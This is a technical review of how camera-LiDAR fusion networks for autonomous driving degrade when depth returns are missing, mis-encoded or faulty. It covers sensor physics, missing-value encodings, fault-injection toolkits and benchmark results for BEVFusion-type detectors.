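# Robustness of Learned Camera and Depth-Sensor Fusion to Missing or Invalid Inputs in Autonomous Driving

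## Camera and depth sensing, and how a network combines them

Most self-driving vehicles carry several kinds of sensor because no single kind measures everything that driving requires. Cameras record colour and texture, while depth sensors, chiefly LiDAR (light detection and ranging, which times laser pulses), measure distance. A neural network combines these streams into one estimate of what is around the vehicle and where, a step called sensor fusion. The network learns to do this from recorded drives on which the sensors mostly worked. On the road, some of the depth data will eventually be missing or wrong, and how accurate the combined estimate remains depends on the network's design and training.

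BEVFusion, a well-known fusion detector, can fail completely when it loses its LiDAR data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested it on a standard driving dataset, first with all its sensors and then without LiDAR. Its accuracy fell from 66.9 to 0.0 out of 100, even though the six cameras still supplied normal images. A detector that used only the cameras scored 32.6 on the same scenes, so the images held enough information for mediocre detection, but BEVFusion made no use of it.

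### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the light that falls on each pixel. This gives an object's direction and usually shows what the object is, but it doesn't determine distance, because a small car nearby and a larger one farther away can cover the same pixels. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates what a sensor measures directly from what software has to infer, and for a single camera, distance is inferred. A network can estimate it from cues such as apparent size and texture. These estimates have become good, but according to the survey, they can still be wrong with high confidence when a scene differs from the training data, and the image contains no sign of the error.

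LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor sends out a laser pulse, times the echo and halves the round trip:

R = cτ / 2

Here R is the distance, c the speed of light and τ the travel time. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. Each distance measured this way is called a depth return. If the sensor measures in a direction but reports no distance, the result is called a missing return. The returns from one rotation form a point cloud, a list of points in 3D space. The point cloud is precise but sparse, so a thin object such as a bicycle may contribute only a few points.

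Radar also measures distance, but with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency shows how fast an object is approaching or receding. Fog and rain affect it less than they affect LiDAR. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, report a range of 200 to 300 metres for radar and 50 to 150 metres for LiDAR, but radar returns are sparser than LiDAR's and locate objects less precisely.

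Two cameras a known distance apart can also measure depth. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of that shift, the disparity d, gives the distance:

Z = fB / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras. Take f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.5 metres. A disparity of 50 pixels then means 10 metres, and one of 10 pixels means 50 metres. If the matching software underestimates the disparity by one pixel, the near object moves from 10 to 10.2 metres and the far one from 50 to 55.6. Stereo error grows roughly with the square of the distance, whereas a given timing error costs a LiDAR the same at any range.

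Stereo software usually outputs a depth map, an image whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. Software can also make a depth map from a LiDAR point cloud by projecting the points into a camera's view, but most pixels stay empty. The other common format is the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, which divides the ground around the vehicle into square cells. If each cell is 0.4 metres wide, an area of 100 by 100 metres takes 250 by 250 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, called features, that encodes what the sensors detected there.

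Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, tested how much measured distances improve detection. They kept the object outlines from an image model fixed and changed only the source of the distances. The system scored 18.3 on the same 100-point scale with distances that a network predicted from the images, and 29.8 with LiDAR distances. Both scores are low partly because the researchers trained nothing on the dataset, so the gap between them matters more than their level.

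### Where the streams can meet

Some systems fuse raw data before the main detector runs. PointPainting attaches to each LiDAR point the class scores that an image network computed at the matching pixel, and a LiDAR detector then processes the painted points. This wastes much of the image. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that with a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of the camera features match any LiDAR point. The system also depends entirely on the point cloud, because it can only use image scores that are attached to a point.

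Other systems fuse finished detections: each sensor has its own detector, or at least its own source of evidence, and a later step combines the results. Deniz and Koçyiğit built a simple version called a camera witness. For every box from a LiDAR detector, a fixed rule checks whether the cameras show an object of the same class at the same place, and lowers the box's confidence if they don't. The rule raised the LiDAR detector's score from 59.6 to 63.0 without any training.

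Late fusion can tolerate the loss of a sensor, but only if the fusion rule accepts detections from either sensor alone. A camera branch that only rescores LiDAR boxes would have nothing to rescore if LiDAR failed, however good the images.

Feature fusion lies between these two. Each sensor has its own branch of the network, which turns raw data into a feature map, and the branches join before the network detects any objects. The joint layers can then combine weak evidence from both sensors, which would already be lost if the system merged only finished boxes. Many leading detectors work like this on a BEV grid, including the one that scored 0.0.

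### One frame through a BEVFusion-type detector

Two research groups published detectors under the name BEVFusion. The opening example uses the MIT version, described by Liu and colleagues. Its camera branch takes six images of 256 by 704 pixels. Image layers reduce each one to a 32 by 88 grid of feature vectors, which at this stage have a direction but no distance.

The network then places these feature vectors in 3D space. For every position, it predicts a probability for each of 118 distances, spaced half a metre apart between 1 and 60 metres. It places a copy of the feature vector at each distance along the camera ray, scaled by the probability. For example, if the vector is f and the network assigns 0.6 to a distance of 20 metres, 0.3 to 20.5 and 0.1 to 21, the copies at those distances are 0.6f, 0.3f and 0.1f, and the rest are zero. With six cameras, 32 × 88 positions per camera and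 118 distances, this makes about two million points per frame. The network adds up the points that fall into the same BEV cell, whatever their height, to produce the camera's BEV map. If the predicted distance is wrong, a car's features land in the wrong cell or spread across several.

As Liu and colleagues describe it, the camera branch does not need LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues also use a version of the lifting step guided by LiDAR points, and in that version losing the LiDAR degrades the camera branch too.

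The LiDAR branch is simpler because the distances are already known. The network groups the points into cells 0.075 metres wide, computes features for each cell, and flattens the result along the height axis to produce a LiDAR map on the same grid.

Now the network joins the maps. It stacks the two feature vectors of each cell into one longer vector (concatenation) and passes the stacked map through convolutional layers, which apply the same small learned filters at every position. Leaving out neighbouring cells, the first such layer computes

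y = W_C x_C + W_L x_L + b

where x_C and x_L are the camera and LiDAR features of the cell, and training sets the weights W_C and W_L and the offset b. The convolutions have a useful side effect. Since they also take in neighbouring cells, they can correct small misalignments that come from inexact camera depth. But the formula contains no term for whether x_L is a real measurement. If the LiDAR is silent, the layer still computes a y, and the later layers receive values unlike those they met in training.

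A detection head turns the fused map into a list of 3D boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. For each class, it produces a heatmap that peaks at likely object centres, and further layers output the size, rotation and velocity of each object. The head takes only the fused map as input, and the network has no separate camera-only output to switch to.

### The dataset and the scores

The scores above come from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 20-second scenes that Caesar and colleagues recorded in Boston and Singapore. The cars carried six cameras, five radars and one spinning LiDAR with 32 beams and a range of up to 70 metres. Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects in two frames per second, labelling about 40,000 frames. Roughly 19% of these frames show rain, and 12% were recorded at night.

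The nuScenes benchmark counts an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point fell on it during recording. When researchers delete LiDAR data afterwards, the object's box remains, so the test is fair. But an object that returned no points to either sensor during recording is not scored, so nuScenes cannot be used to measure how well cameras make up for that kind of gap.

The main measure is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre is within a set ground distance of the centre of a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision, and average precision summarises precision across recall levels as one number. nuScenes computes average precision for ten classes at four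 distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), then averages the 40 results.

The calculation ignores every part of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10%. A detector that scores 0.0 may therefore still produce a few correct boxes, but too few to raise the score, or too many false ones alongside them.

The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, E))]

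The sum runs over five average errors E, for position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). In this formula mAP and NDS run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply them by 100. Caesar and colleagues compared a LiDAR detector, PointPillars, with a camera detector, MonoDIS. PointPillars had an mAP of 30.5 and MonoDIS 30.4, but their NDS was 45.3 and 38.4. MonoDIS had the lower NDS mainly because its velocity estimates were off by 1.55 metres per second on average, against 0.32 for PointPillars, and it located objects less accurately. Results also differed widely between classes. PointPillars scored 68.4 on cars and 1.1 on bicycles, while MonoDIS scored 47.8 and 24.5.

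Neither measure involves any driving. A missed car that is parked 45 metres behind the vehicle costs as much as a missed car directly ahead. To find out whether detection errors lead to collisions, researchers let the software drive in a simulator, often CARLA. Its driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, R, times an infraction score, P. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*,

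P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n counts the infractions of each type and c is that type's coefficient: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light. The final figure is the average over all routes.

Older CARLA scores are not comparable with newer ones because the scoring formula has changed. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied P by a fixed factor for every infraction, 0.6 for a vehicle collision. Consider a car that has hit two vehicles by the halfway point and will hit two more if it continues. Under the old formula, stopping earns 50 × 0.6² = 18 points and finishing earns 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13. The CARLA organisers changed the formula because teams could gain by stopping early. Under the new one, stopping earns 20.8 points and finishing earns 26.3.

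### Fault, error and failure

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) applies these definitions to cameras, LiDAR and radar. For example, a loss of power to a LiDAR's laser diode is a fault, the resulting gaps in the point cloud are errors, and the sensor has failed when it no longer delivers usable distances.

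ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain from fault to failure repeats at that level. A LiDAR that sends no data is a failure for its manufacturer but a fault for the engineers of the fusion system, who must keep it from causing a failure to brake.

In dense fog, a working LiDAR may get no echo from a car 60 metres ahead because the fog absorbs and scatters the light. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from insufficient performance like this, and from insufficient specification. It excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262, which does not deal with limits of normal performance. A design that never states what the detector should do without LiDAR would be insufficiently specified.

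Possenti and colleagues classify hardware, calibration and software problems under ISO 26262 and weather under ISO 21448, though like most perception researchers they use the word "fault" for both. The two can look identical in the data. A dead laser and fog may leave the same gap in the point cloud, even though the laser needs repair and fog requires the car to slow down.

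## How depth measurements go missing and how the loss is recorded

A LiDAR reports a distance only if enough of the light it emits returns for its receiver to detect. Otherwise, software has to represent the missing distance in the data, and a poor choice of representation can make it look like a real measurement.

### Why a pulse does not come back

When a pulse hits a matt surface wide enough to catch the whole beam, the surface absorbs part of the light and scatters the rest in all directions. The receiver collects only the small share that heads its way, and this share shrinks with the square of the distance:

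P = Kρ / R²

Here P is the received power, ρ the surface's reflectivity, R the distance, and K a constant that covers the strength of the laser and the optics. If the receiver needs at least the power P_min to recognise an echo, it can detect the surface up to

R_max = √(Kρ / P_min)

A LiDAR's range grows with the square root of the target's reflectivity. The LiDAR used in *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches 200 metres on a target with 10% reflectivity. On a very dark surface with 2% reflectivity, it would reach 200 × √(0.02 / 0.10), or about 89 metres, ignoring losses in the air.

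Objects narrower than the beam, such as cables, return less than this because part of the light misses them. Surfaces at a shallow angle also return less, most importantly the road. For a sensor mounted 1.8 metres above a flat road, the angle becomes shallower with distance, so the received power falls with the cube of the distance. If the road scatters light evenly and has 10% reflectivity, the sensor described above loses it at about 42 metres. Rain shortens this distance further. Guo and colleagues explain that wet asphalt acts partly like a mirror and returns fewer valid points. Possenti and colleagues attribute the missing ground returns to absorption by the water, which can happen at the same time as the mirror-like reflection.

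A polished surface reflects a LiDAR pulse in a single direction, so no light comes straight back unless the surface faces the sensor squarely. Sometimes the deflected pulse hits another object and returns along the same path. If a mirror 20 metres away deflects a pulse onto a car 15 metres from the mirror, the sensor reports a point 35 metres away, in the direction of the mirror. Glass lets most of the light through, so the sensor may measure the wall behind a pane instead of the pane itself.

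Some beams hit nothing within the sensor's range because they go into open sky or down a long, empty stretch of road. Objects can also be too near to detect. Part of each pulse reflects off the sensor's own window, and a receiver that ignores the first five nanoseconds to exclude this reflection cannot detect anything within 75 centimetres.

Fog dims the light on the way out and back, which multiplies the echo's power by e^(−2σR), where the extinction coefficient σ describes how quickly the fog dims a beam. Possenti and colleagues link σ to visibility with the formula V = 3.912/σ, where V is the distance at which contrast has dropped to 2%. With a visibility of 100 metres, σ is 0.039 per metre, and less than 1% of the light survives the round trip to a car 60 metres away. Combined with the range relation, this fog loss cuts the range for a 10% target from 200 metres to about 41, and for a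 2% target from 89 to about 29.

Dirt on the sensor window also weakens the light twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. A film that lets half the light through therefore leaves a quarter of the power, which halves the detection range for every target. Thick mud leaves a blind patch. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong light, for example from another car's high beams, occupies the detector and reduces both range and point density.

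Wear inside the sensor has similar effects. A laser that has aged to half its power reaches only 71% as far, so a range of 200 metres falls to 141. A dead beam in a 32-beam LiDAR removes only 3% of the measurements, but the same ring is missing in every rotation, and that beam may have been the only one to hit a low, distant object.

A sensor can lose a point even when the echo is strong. Possenti and colleagues describe faulty firmware filters that discard a whole band of distances, and lost data packets that remove a sector of the scan. If a sensor sends each rotation in 100 packets, one lost packet leaves a gap of 3.6 degrees, which is almost two metres wide at 30 metres and could hide a pedestrian.

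### Missing, false, stale and misaligned data

A point cloud can also be wrong without having any gaps. False points come from mirrors, fog droplets close to the sensor, worn photodetectors, and crosstalk, in which a LiDAR picks up another vehicle's pulses. Stale data was correct when the sensor measured it but arrives late or repeats. Misaligned data contains correct distances assigned to the wrong positions, usually because something has knocked or shaken the sensor out of place.

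Tian and colleagues model eight LiDAR faults, of which only three mainly remove returns: lost beams, a covered window and strong light. In two others, the whole sensor turns or shifts on a bumpy road. The remaining three, circuit noise, crosstalk and electromagnetic interference, disturb the signal.

A LiDAR rotated one degree out of alignment places a car 50 metres away 87 centimetres to the side of its true position. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of one to eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. If a vehicle is approaching a stationary car at 20 metres per second, data this old shows the car 2 to 16 metres too far away. A validity mask that only records gaps would mark all of these points as valid.

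### What a missing return rules out

A return at 40 metres shows that there is a surface at that distance and usually that the path to it is clear, while a missing return shows only that no surface along the beam sent back a detectable echo.

A missing return leaves the same gap in the point cloud in clear air, in fog and behind thick mud, but the surfaces it rules out depend on the conditions. With a clean window and clear air, the sensor in the range calculation would have detected any broad surface with 10% reflectivity within 200 metres, and any with 2% reflectivity within 89 metres. In the fog of the earlier example, those distances fall to 41 and 29 metres, and with thick mud on the window, a missing return rules out nothing.

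A missing return can therefore mean either empty space or a blocked sensor. If the software treats every missing return as free space, it will usually be right, because many beams point at the sky, but it will also treat the road as free when mud covers the sensor's window. If it treats every missing return as an obstacle, the car can hardly move. Distinguishing the two cases requires further evidence, such as earlier frames or camera images, and is a problem for fault detection.

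### How software represents a missing return

Software has several ways to store the absence of a distance, and later code can misread each of them.

| Encoding | What the data contains | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Point left out | No entry for that direction | The space is empty, or the sensor never measured there |
| Zero | A distance of 0 metres | An object is touching the sensor |
| Not-a-number (NaN) | A special value for undefined results | Comparisons come out false, and sums become NaN |
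| Maximum range | For example, 200 metres | There is a surface at 200 metres, or free space up to it |
| Separate validity mask | Ones and zeros alongside the depth map | Code that ignores the mask uses the filler value as a distance |
| Per-point flag | A status field for each point | Code that copies only the coordinates treats flagged points as good |

Suppose a car is programmed to brake if the distance ahead is below 10 metres. If the software stores a missing return as zero, the car brakes even when the road is clear. If it stores NaN, the comparison "below 10" is false, so the car doesn't brake. If it stores the maximum range, the car doesn't brake either, even if mud covers the sensor's window. Whether the car brakes on a missing return therefore depends on a choice that a programmer may have made for convenience.

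Zeros also corrupt averages. If a program halves the resolution of a depth map by averaging blocks of four pixels, a block with distances of 20, 20, 0 and 0 metres becomes 10 metres, where there is no object. NaN is harder to overlook because it spreads. One NaN in the input of a 3 by 3 convolution makes nine output values NaN, and a second such layer raises that to 25. Multiplying by a mask doesn't remove it, since zero times NaN is still NaN, so the software has to replace the value first.

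Point clouds usually omit missing measurements. Software can work out which directions are missing only if it knows the sensor's scan pattern. A BEVFusion-type detector discards that information when it sorts the points into grid cells. A cell without points looks the same whether the beams passed through it freely, a truck in front blocked them, or the laser had failed.

A separate mask keeps filler values from being mistaken for measurements, as long as every step that crops, shifts or rescales the depth map does the same to the mask. Some networks take the mask as an input, but a mask of ones and zeros doesn't record why a value is missing.

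### How the ROVR dataset marks invalid depth

ROVR, the dataset by Guo and colleagues, contains about 200,000 frames from North America, Europe and Asia. Its creators project each LiDAR sweep into the camera image to produce a depth map, and they mark a return invalid under any of three conditions:

- Its intensity is below the noise floor that the LiDAR reports.
- It falls on a part of the image where software has detected lens flare or a reflection in the windscreen.
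- Direct sunlight hits the LiDAR and the manufacturer's validity flag for the point is off.

They set these pixels to zero and exclude them from training and evaluation. The second condition concerns the camera more than the LiDAR, because the distance may be valid even when the corresponding pixel is not.

Guo and colleagues also reject whole frames if more than 90% of the depth pixels are invalid, if LiDAR and camera are more than 2 milliseconds apart, or if the satellite position is uncertain by more than 10 centimetres. A person reviews any sequence with more than 5% of its frames rejected. This stage removes about 2.4% of the recorded hours.

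The 90% limit probably applies only to pixels that received a LiDAR point, though Guo and colleagues don't specify this. It cannot apply to all pixels in the image, because it would then reject the typical frame. On average, only 2.1% of pixels on rural roads and 3.4% on highways hold a valid distance. The LiDAR produces 1.2 million points per second in five sweeps, or 240,000 per sweep, for an image of about 2.07 million pixels. Even if every point returned and landed on a separate pixel, 88% of the pixels would stay empty.

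A zero in a ROVR depth map can therefore mean that no beam pointed at the pixel, that a beam got no echo, or that the software rejected the echo. The maps may also store large distances incorrectly. Guo and colleagues describe them as 16-bit images in millimetres, which can hold distances only up to 65.5 metres, yet they report returns up to 200 metres and evaluate up to 80. Unless the files use a different scale, distances beyond the limit get cut off or wrap around, and 80 metres would wrap to 14.5.

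Masking is reasonable when training a network to estimate depth, because the network shouldn't learn from false distances, but it also affects what the test scores mean. Guo and colleagues call rain the hardest condition, yet two of the three networks they trained on ROVR had a slightly lower relative error in rain than in normal conditions (0.17 against 0.18, and 0.18 against 0.20). The third network's error rose from 0.21 to 0.29. The lower errors may occur because the wet road returns fewer points, so fewer of the difficult pixels count towards the score. But the rain test has only 599 frames, and different roads may explain the result just as well.

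Rejecting nearly empty frames has a similar side effect. It removes the recordings a fusion network would need to learn what to do when the LiDAR detects almost nothing.

### What a sensor can report about itself

The manufacturer's flag in ROVR applies to single points, but a sensor can also report its overall condition. ISO 23150, the standard for the data that sensors send to a fusion unit, lists many such signals (ISO, 2021). Each message can include a data qualifier, the number of valid detections, time stamps and a message counter, which would help expose stale data. Signals for individual detections give the probability that the object exists, the signal-to-noise ratio and the probability of free space. Supporting messages cover blockage, the reasons for a reduced field of view, detected defects, reduced transmit power and clock synchronisation.

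In June 2026 a series of documents replaced the single standard. Part 20 (ISO, 2026) divides the supporting messages into three groups. Performance messages cover rain, fog and snow in the observed area, as well as dirt, condensation and scratches on the sensor, and can give separate values for different measurement ranges. Health messages cover internal conditions, such as defects and cleaning, for the sensor as a whole. Calibration messages, which are new, cover position and alignment. A sensor could therefore report whether fog or a failed laser caused a gap in its measurements. ISO notes that a fusion unit may need these messages to interpret the detections correctly.

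However, they don't settle how to encode a missing return. Part 12, on LiDAR, excludes raw data interfaces (ISO, 2026), so manufacturers can still use a zero, a NaN or a gap in the raw point cloud. A blockage message also doesn't help a network that has no input for it. The BEVFusion detector described earlier takes only images and points, so its engineers would have to add a separate input for the sensor's status.

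### A catalogue of faults and a tool for injecting them

Recordings of real sensor faults are scarce, and most public datasets of difficult conditions concentrate on weather. Possenti and colleagues therefore published a catalogue of faults for cameras, LiDAR and radar, together with software that adds the faults to normal recordings. The software has 94 routines, 27 of them for LiDAR, and both the catalogue and the software sort faults by cause into five categories:

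| Category | LiDAR examples | LiDAR routines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ageing laser, worn scanner, loose connector | 8 |
| Environmental | Fog, dirty window, wet ground, crosstalk | 10 |
| Calibration | Shifted mounting, drift with temperature | 2 |
| Software | Lost packets, faulty filter, late data, crashed driver | 4 |
| Synergistic (several causes at once) | Faulty scanner in fog | 3 |

The software category covers only the sensor's own processing, not errors in the perception network. Possenti and colleagues derived the synergistic faults by combining entries from the other categories, so these are plausible combinations rather than documented incidents.

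Sorting faults by cause is useful for repairs and safety analysis, but a network receives only the symptoms, which don't match those categories. Dirt, a worn scanner and lost packets can all remove a sector of the point cloud. Conversely, two faults that both stop new data from arriving can produce different symptoms. In the toolkit, a crashed LiDAR driver produces an empty point cloud, while frozen electronics repeat the last good frame. A test that only deletes the point cloud would miss the second case, in which the network receives a complete, plausible but outdated scene.

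The toolkit works on recordings from Boreas, a driving dataset with a 128-beam LiDAR. Its routines remove points, add false ones, reduce the intensity of points or move the whole cloud. A fault lasts for a run of consecutive frames, and its cause determines whether its pattern changes during that time. Dirt stays on the same part of the window, while transient disturbances differ from frame to frame. Most faults come in four levels of severity. For every frame, the toolkit records the fault, its severity and the random seed so that other researchers can reproduce the same damage.

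It also marks each false LiDAR point by setting two of its extra fields, the beam number and the time, to NaN. This makes the points easy to find afterwards, but false points from a real sensor carry no such mark. Anyone who trains a fault detector on this data has to remove the marks first, or the detector may learn to recognize them instead of the faults.

The severity levels are rough. For fog, the toolkit weakens the intensities with the formula given earlier and deletes every return beyond the visibility V. By the range calculation, when visibility is 100 metres, the LiDAR in ROVR would lose a 10% target at less than 50 metres. Possenti and colleagues present the cut-off as a severity setting, not as a model of LiDAR range. They haven't calibrated any of the levels against damaged sensors or real weather, so a detector's score at the "severe" level can show how sensitive it is to a fault,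 but not how well it would work on a particular foggy day.

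## What unprotected fusion networks do when depth is lost

Researchers usually train fusion detectors only on complete recordings. To test how missing depth data affects these networks, they corrupt the recordings in a test set, leave the labels unchanged, and compare the scores before and after.

### Seven simulated faults

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, built an early toolkit for such tests. It simulates seven faults they identified in real driving data.

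| Fault | How the toolkit simulates it |
|---|---|
| Narrow LiDAR view | Keeps only the points within 90 or 60 degrees of straight ahead, or none at all |
| Objects without returns | Deletes all of an object's points with a probability of 50% |
| Missing cameras | Removes one camera, or all except the front one |
| Dirty lens | Pastes photographed mud spots onto the images |
| Misaligned camera | Rotates each camera by 1 to 5 degrees and shifts it by 0.5 to 1 centimetre |
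| Stuck LiDAR | Repeats the previous point cloud in half of the frames |
| Stuck camera | Repeats the previous images in half of the frames |

The narrow view is often a design choice, because some production cars carry only a forward-facing LiDAR. The second fault comes from a rainy drive, when a black car returned almost no points while a white car beside it looked normal.

When Yu and colleagues removed every LiDAR point, all three fusion detectors they tested scored 0 on both the nuScenes and Waymo datasets. When the LiDAR's view was limited to 120 degrees, a third of the full circle, the fusion detector TransFusion kept 30% of its mAP, and CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, kept 27%. When half of the objects lost their LiDAR returns, TransFusion kept 52% and CenterPoint 50%. Although all six cameras worked throughout, TransFusion lost almost as large a share of its score as the detector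 without cameras.

### Scores with and without each sensor

Zhang and colleagues repeated several of these tests in 2026 with newer detectors. The table gives the mAP of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint and seven fusion detectors without special protection. BEVFusion-AD is the second of the two detectors called BEVFusion.

| Detector | Complete data | 4 LiDAR beams | 120° LiDAR view | Half of objects without returns | No cameras | No LiDAR |
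|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 56.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 23.4 | – | 0.0 |
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 33.7 | 61.1 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 41.2 | 20.2 | 34.3 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 43.4 | 21.1 | 35.2 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.8 | 46.5 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 46.1 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| UniTR | 70.2 | 46.8 | 21.7 | 39.3 | 62.4 | 0.1 |
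| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 48.1 | 23.8 | 41.1 | 57.8 | 0.0 |

These fusion detectors lose between 6 and 13 points without any cameras, and practically their entire score without LiDAR. Images do help while some LiDAR data remains. With four of the 32 beams left, BEVFusion-MIT keeps 62% of its score, while the LiDAR-only CenterPoint keeps 35%. The network therefore uses images mainly to support what the LiDAR has detected.

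In *SB-BEVFusion*, a separate group (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same collapse. The slightly modified BEVFusion they trained scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 with LiDAR only and 1.1 with cameras only.

The two groups' results differ for partial loss, however. With only four LiDAR beams left, BEVFusion has an NDS of 52.4 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues but 30.5 in those by Essl and colleagues, although the clean scores are nearly equal. The benchmarks may keep different beams. Detectors on nuScenes also commonly merge the current LiDAR sweep with earlier ones, so the score depends on whether the earlier sweeps lose beams too. A four-beam score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the beams were removed.

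Yu and colleagues propose a reasonable minimum for fusion, which is that a detector that loses one sensor should do no worse than one built for the remaining sensor. BEVFusion-MIT does not meet this minimum without LiDAR. It scores 0, compared with 32.6 for the camera-only detector mentioned at the start.

Better camera detectors can score well above 32.6 from images. StreamPETR scores 55.0 in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* by Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026). They ran it alongside a LiDAR detector and recorded which of the two found each of 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the LiDAR detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. The camera detector therefore found 63% of the objects that the LiDAR detector found, and 84% of those within 10 metres of the car. The exact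 shares depend on the two detectors, but most nearby objects were still detectable without LiDAR.

### Why the working cameras don't help

The collapse begins where the network joins the two feature maps. Take one BEV cell that contains a car, and suppose that each sensor contributes just two features, (1, 2) from the cameras and (4, 3) from the LiDAR. The joined vector is (1, 2, 4, 3). If training has produced the weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 and an offset of −3, the layer computes

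y = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 − 3 = 2.7

For a cell of empty road, with camera features (0.2, 0.1) and LiDAR features (0, 0), the result is −2.92. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is 2.7 for the car cell and 0 for the empty cell, so later layers can easily distinguish the two.

Now the LiDAR fails and its half of the vector becomes zero. For the car cell, the layer computes

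y = 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0 + 0 − 3 = −2.3

ReLU turns this into 0, the same value as for empty road. The camera features haven't changed, and their contributions still differ (0.7 for the car, 0.08 for the road). But training set the offset for sums that include LiDAR, and without LiDAR it makes both sums negative. With an offset of −0.3, the cameras alone would have produced 0.4 for the car and 0 for the road.

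A real layer has hundreds of features and many outputs, so some camera information reaches the later layers. It arrives in combinations that did not occur in training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a severe distribution shift. Many networks also subtract averages recorded during training, which has the same effect as the offset in the example. In complete recordings, a cell without LiDAR features usually contains no object, so an all-zero LiDAR map resembles a scene with no objects.

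In some designs, even the image branch needs LiDAR. Zhang and colleagues' protected detector, Grace-BEV, projects the images onto the BEV grid in two ways, one guided by LiDAR and one not, and a learned gate mixes the results. When they removed the LiDAR data and forced the trained network to use one projection at a time, it scored 31.6 with the independent projection and 0.0 with the guided one.

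The missing guidance may not explain all of that difference. With four beams left, the guided projection scored 0.1, while the ordinary BEVFusion-MIT scored 41.2. The network had learned to use a mixture of both projections, so forcing it to use one may also have lowered the score.

TransFusion depends on LiDAR at another point. It represents each possible object by a query, a feature vector that later layers refine with sensor data. According to *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), TransFusion creates these queries from the point cloud alone. Without points it has no sensible queries, so the later stage that uses the images has nothing useful to refine. *CrossRay3D* (2025) also attributes TransFusion's failure to this two-stage design.

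The same paper reports that SparseFusion cannot run if either sensor is completely absent, yet in the table above it scores 57.8 without cameras. The testers probably replaced the camera images with zeros. A network that requires six images can still process six black ones, although its output is degraded, but it may crash if it receives no images.

Training adds to the dependence on LiDAR. It adjusts all weights to reduce a single error, that of the final detections, and the more informative sensor reduces this error first. In a simple classifier, each training step changes a camera weight in proportion to

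(p − t) × x_C

where p is the predicted probability of an object, t is 1 if there is one and 0 if not, and x_C is the camera feature. At the start, p is about 0.5 for a real object, so the first factor has a size of 0.5. If the LiDAR features alone soon raise p to 0.98, the factor shrinks to 0.02. The camera weights then learn 25 times more slowly, even if they have learned very little so far. Researchers call this modality dominance.

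LiDAR has an early advantage in training because its features already lie at the right distance, whereas the camera branch must first learn to estimate distance. Consistent with this explanation, TransFusion still scored 64.4 when Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one, compared with 66.9 on complete data. But these experiments don't separate the effects of training from those of the architecture, and the relative size of the two effects probably differs between detectors.

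### Brief, partial and combined losses

Sensors may also drop out for only a few frames at a time. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, removed each sensor's data randomly and independently, so both could be missing from the same frame. BEVFusion scored 68.7 on complete data, 60.7 when each sensor was absent 10% of the time, 43.3 at 30% and 27.7 at 50%.

A rough calculation comes close to these scores. At a rate of 30%, both sensors are present in 49% of frames and only the LiDAR in 21%. If frames with LiDAR alone score about 56 and frames without LiDAR score 0, the average is 0.49 × 68.7 + 0.21 × 56, or about 45. The same method gives 61 at 10% and 31 at 50%. mAP isn't an average over frames, but the agreement suggests that a brief LiDAR loss is about as harmful per frame as a permanent one.

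NDS understates this damage. In the same experiment, it fell by 30% at the highest rate, from 71.5 to 50.4, while mAP fell by 60%. The half of NDS that measures box accuracy barely changed, from 37.1 to 36.5 points. The boxes that BEVFusion still produced were about as accurate as before, but it missed far more objects.

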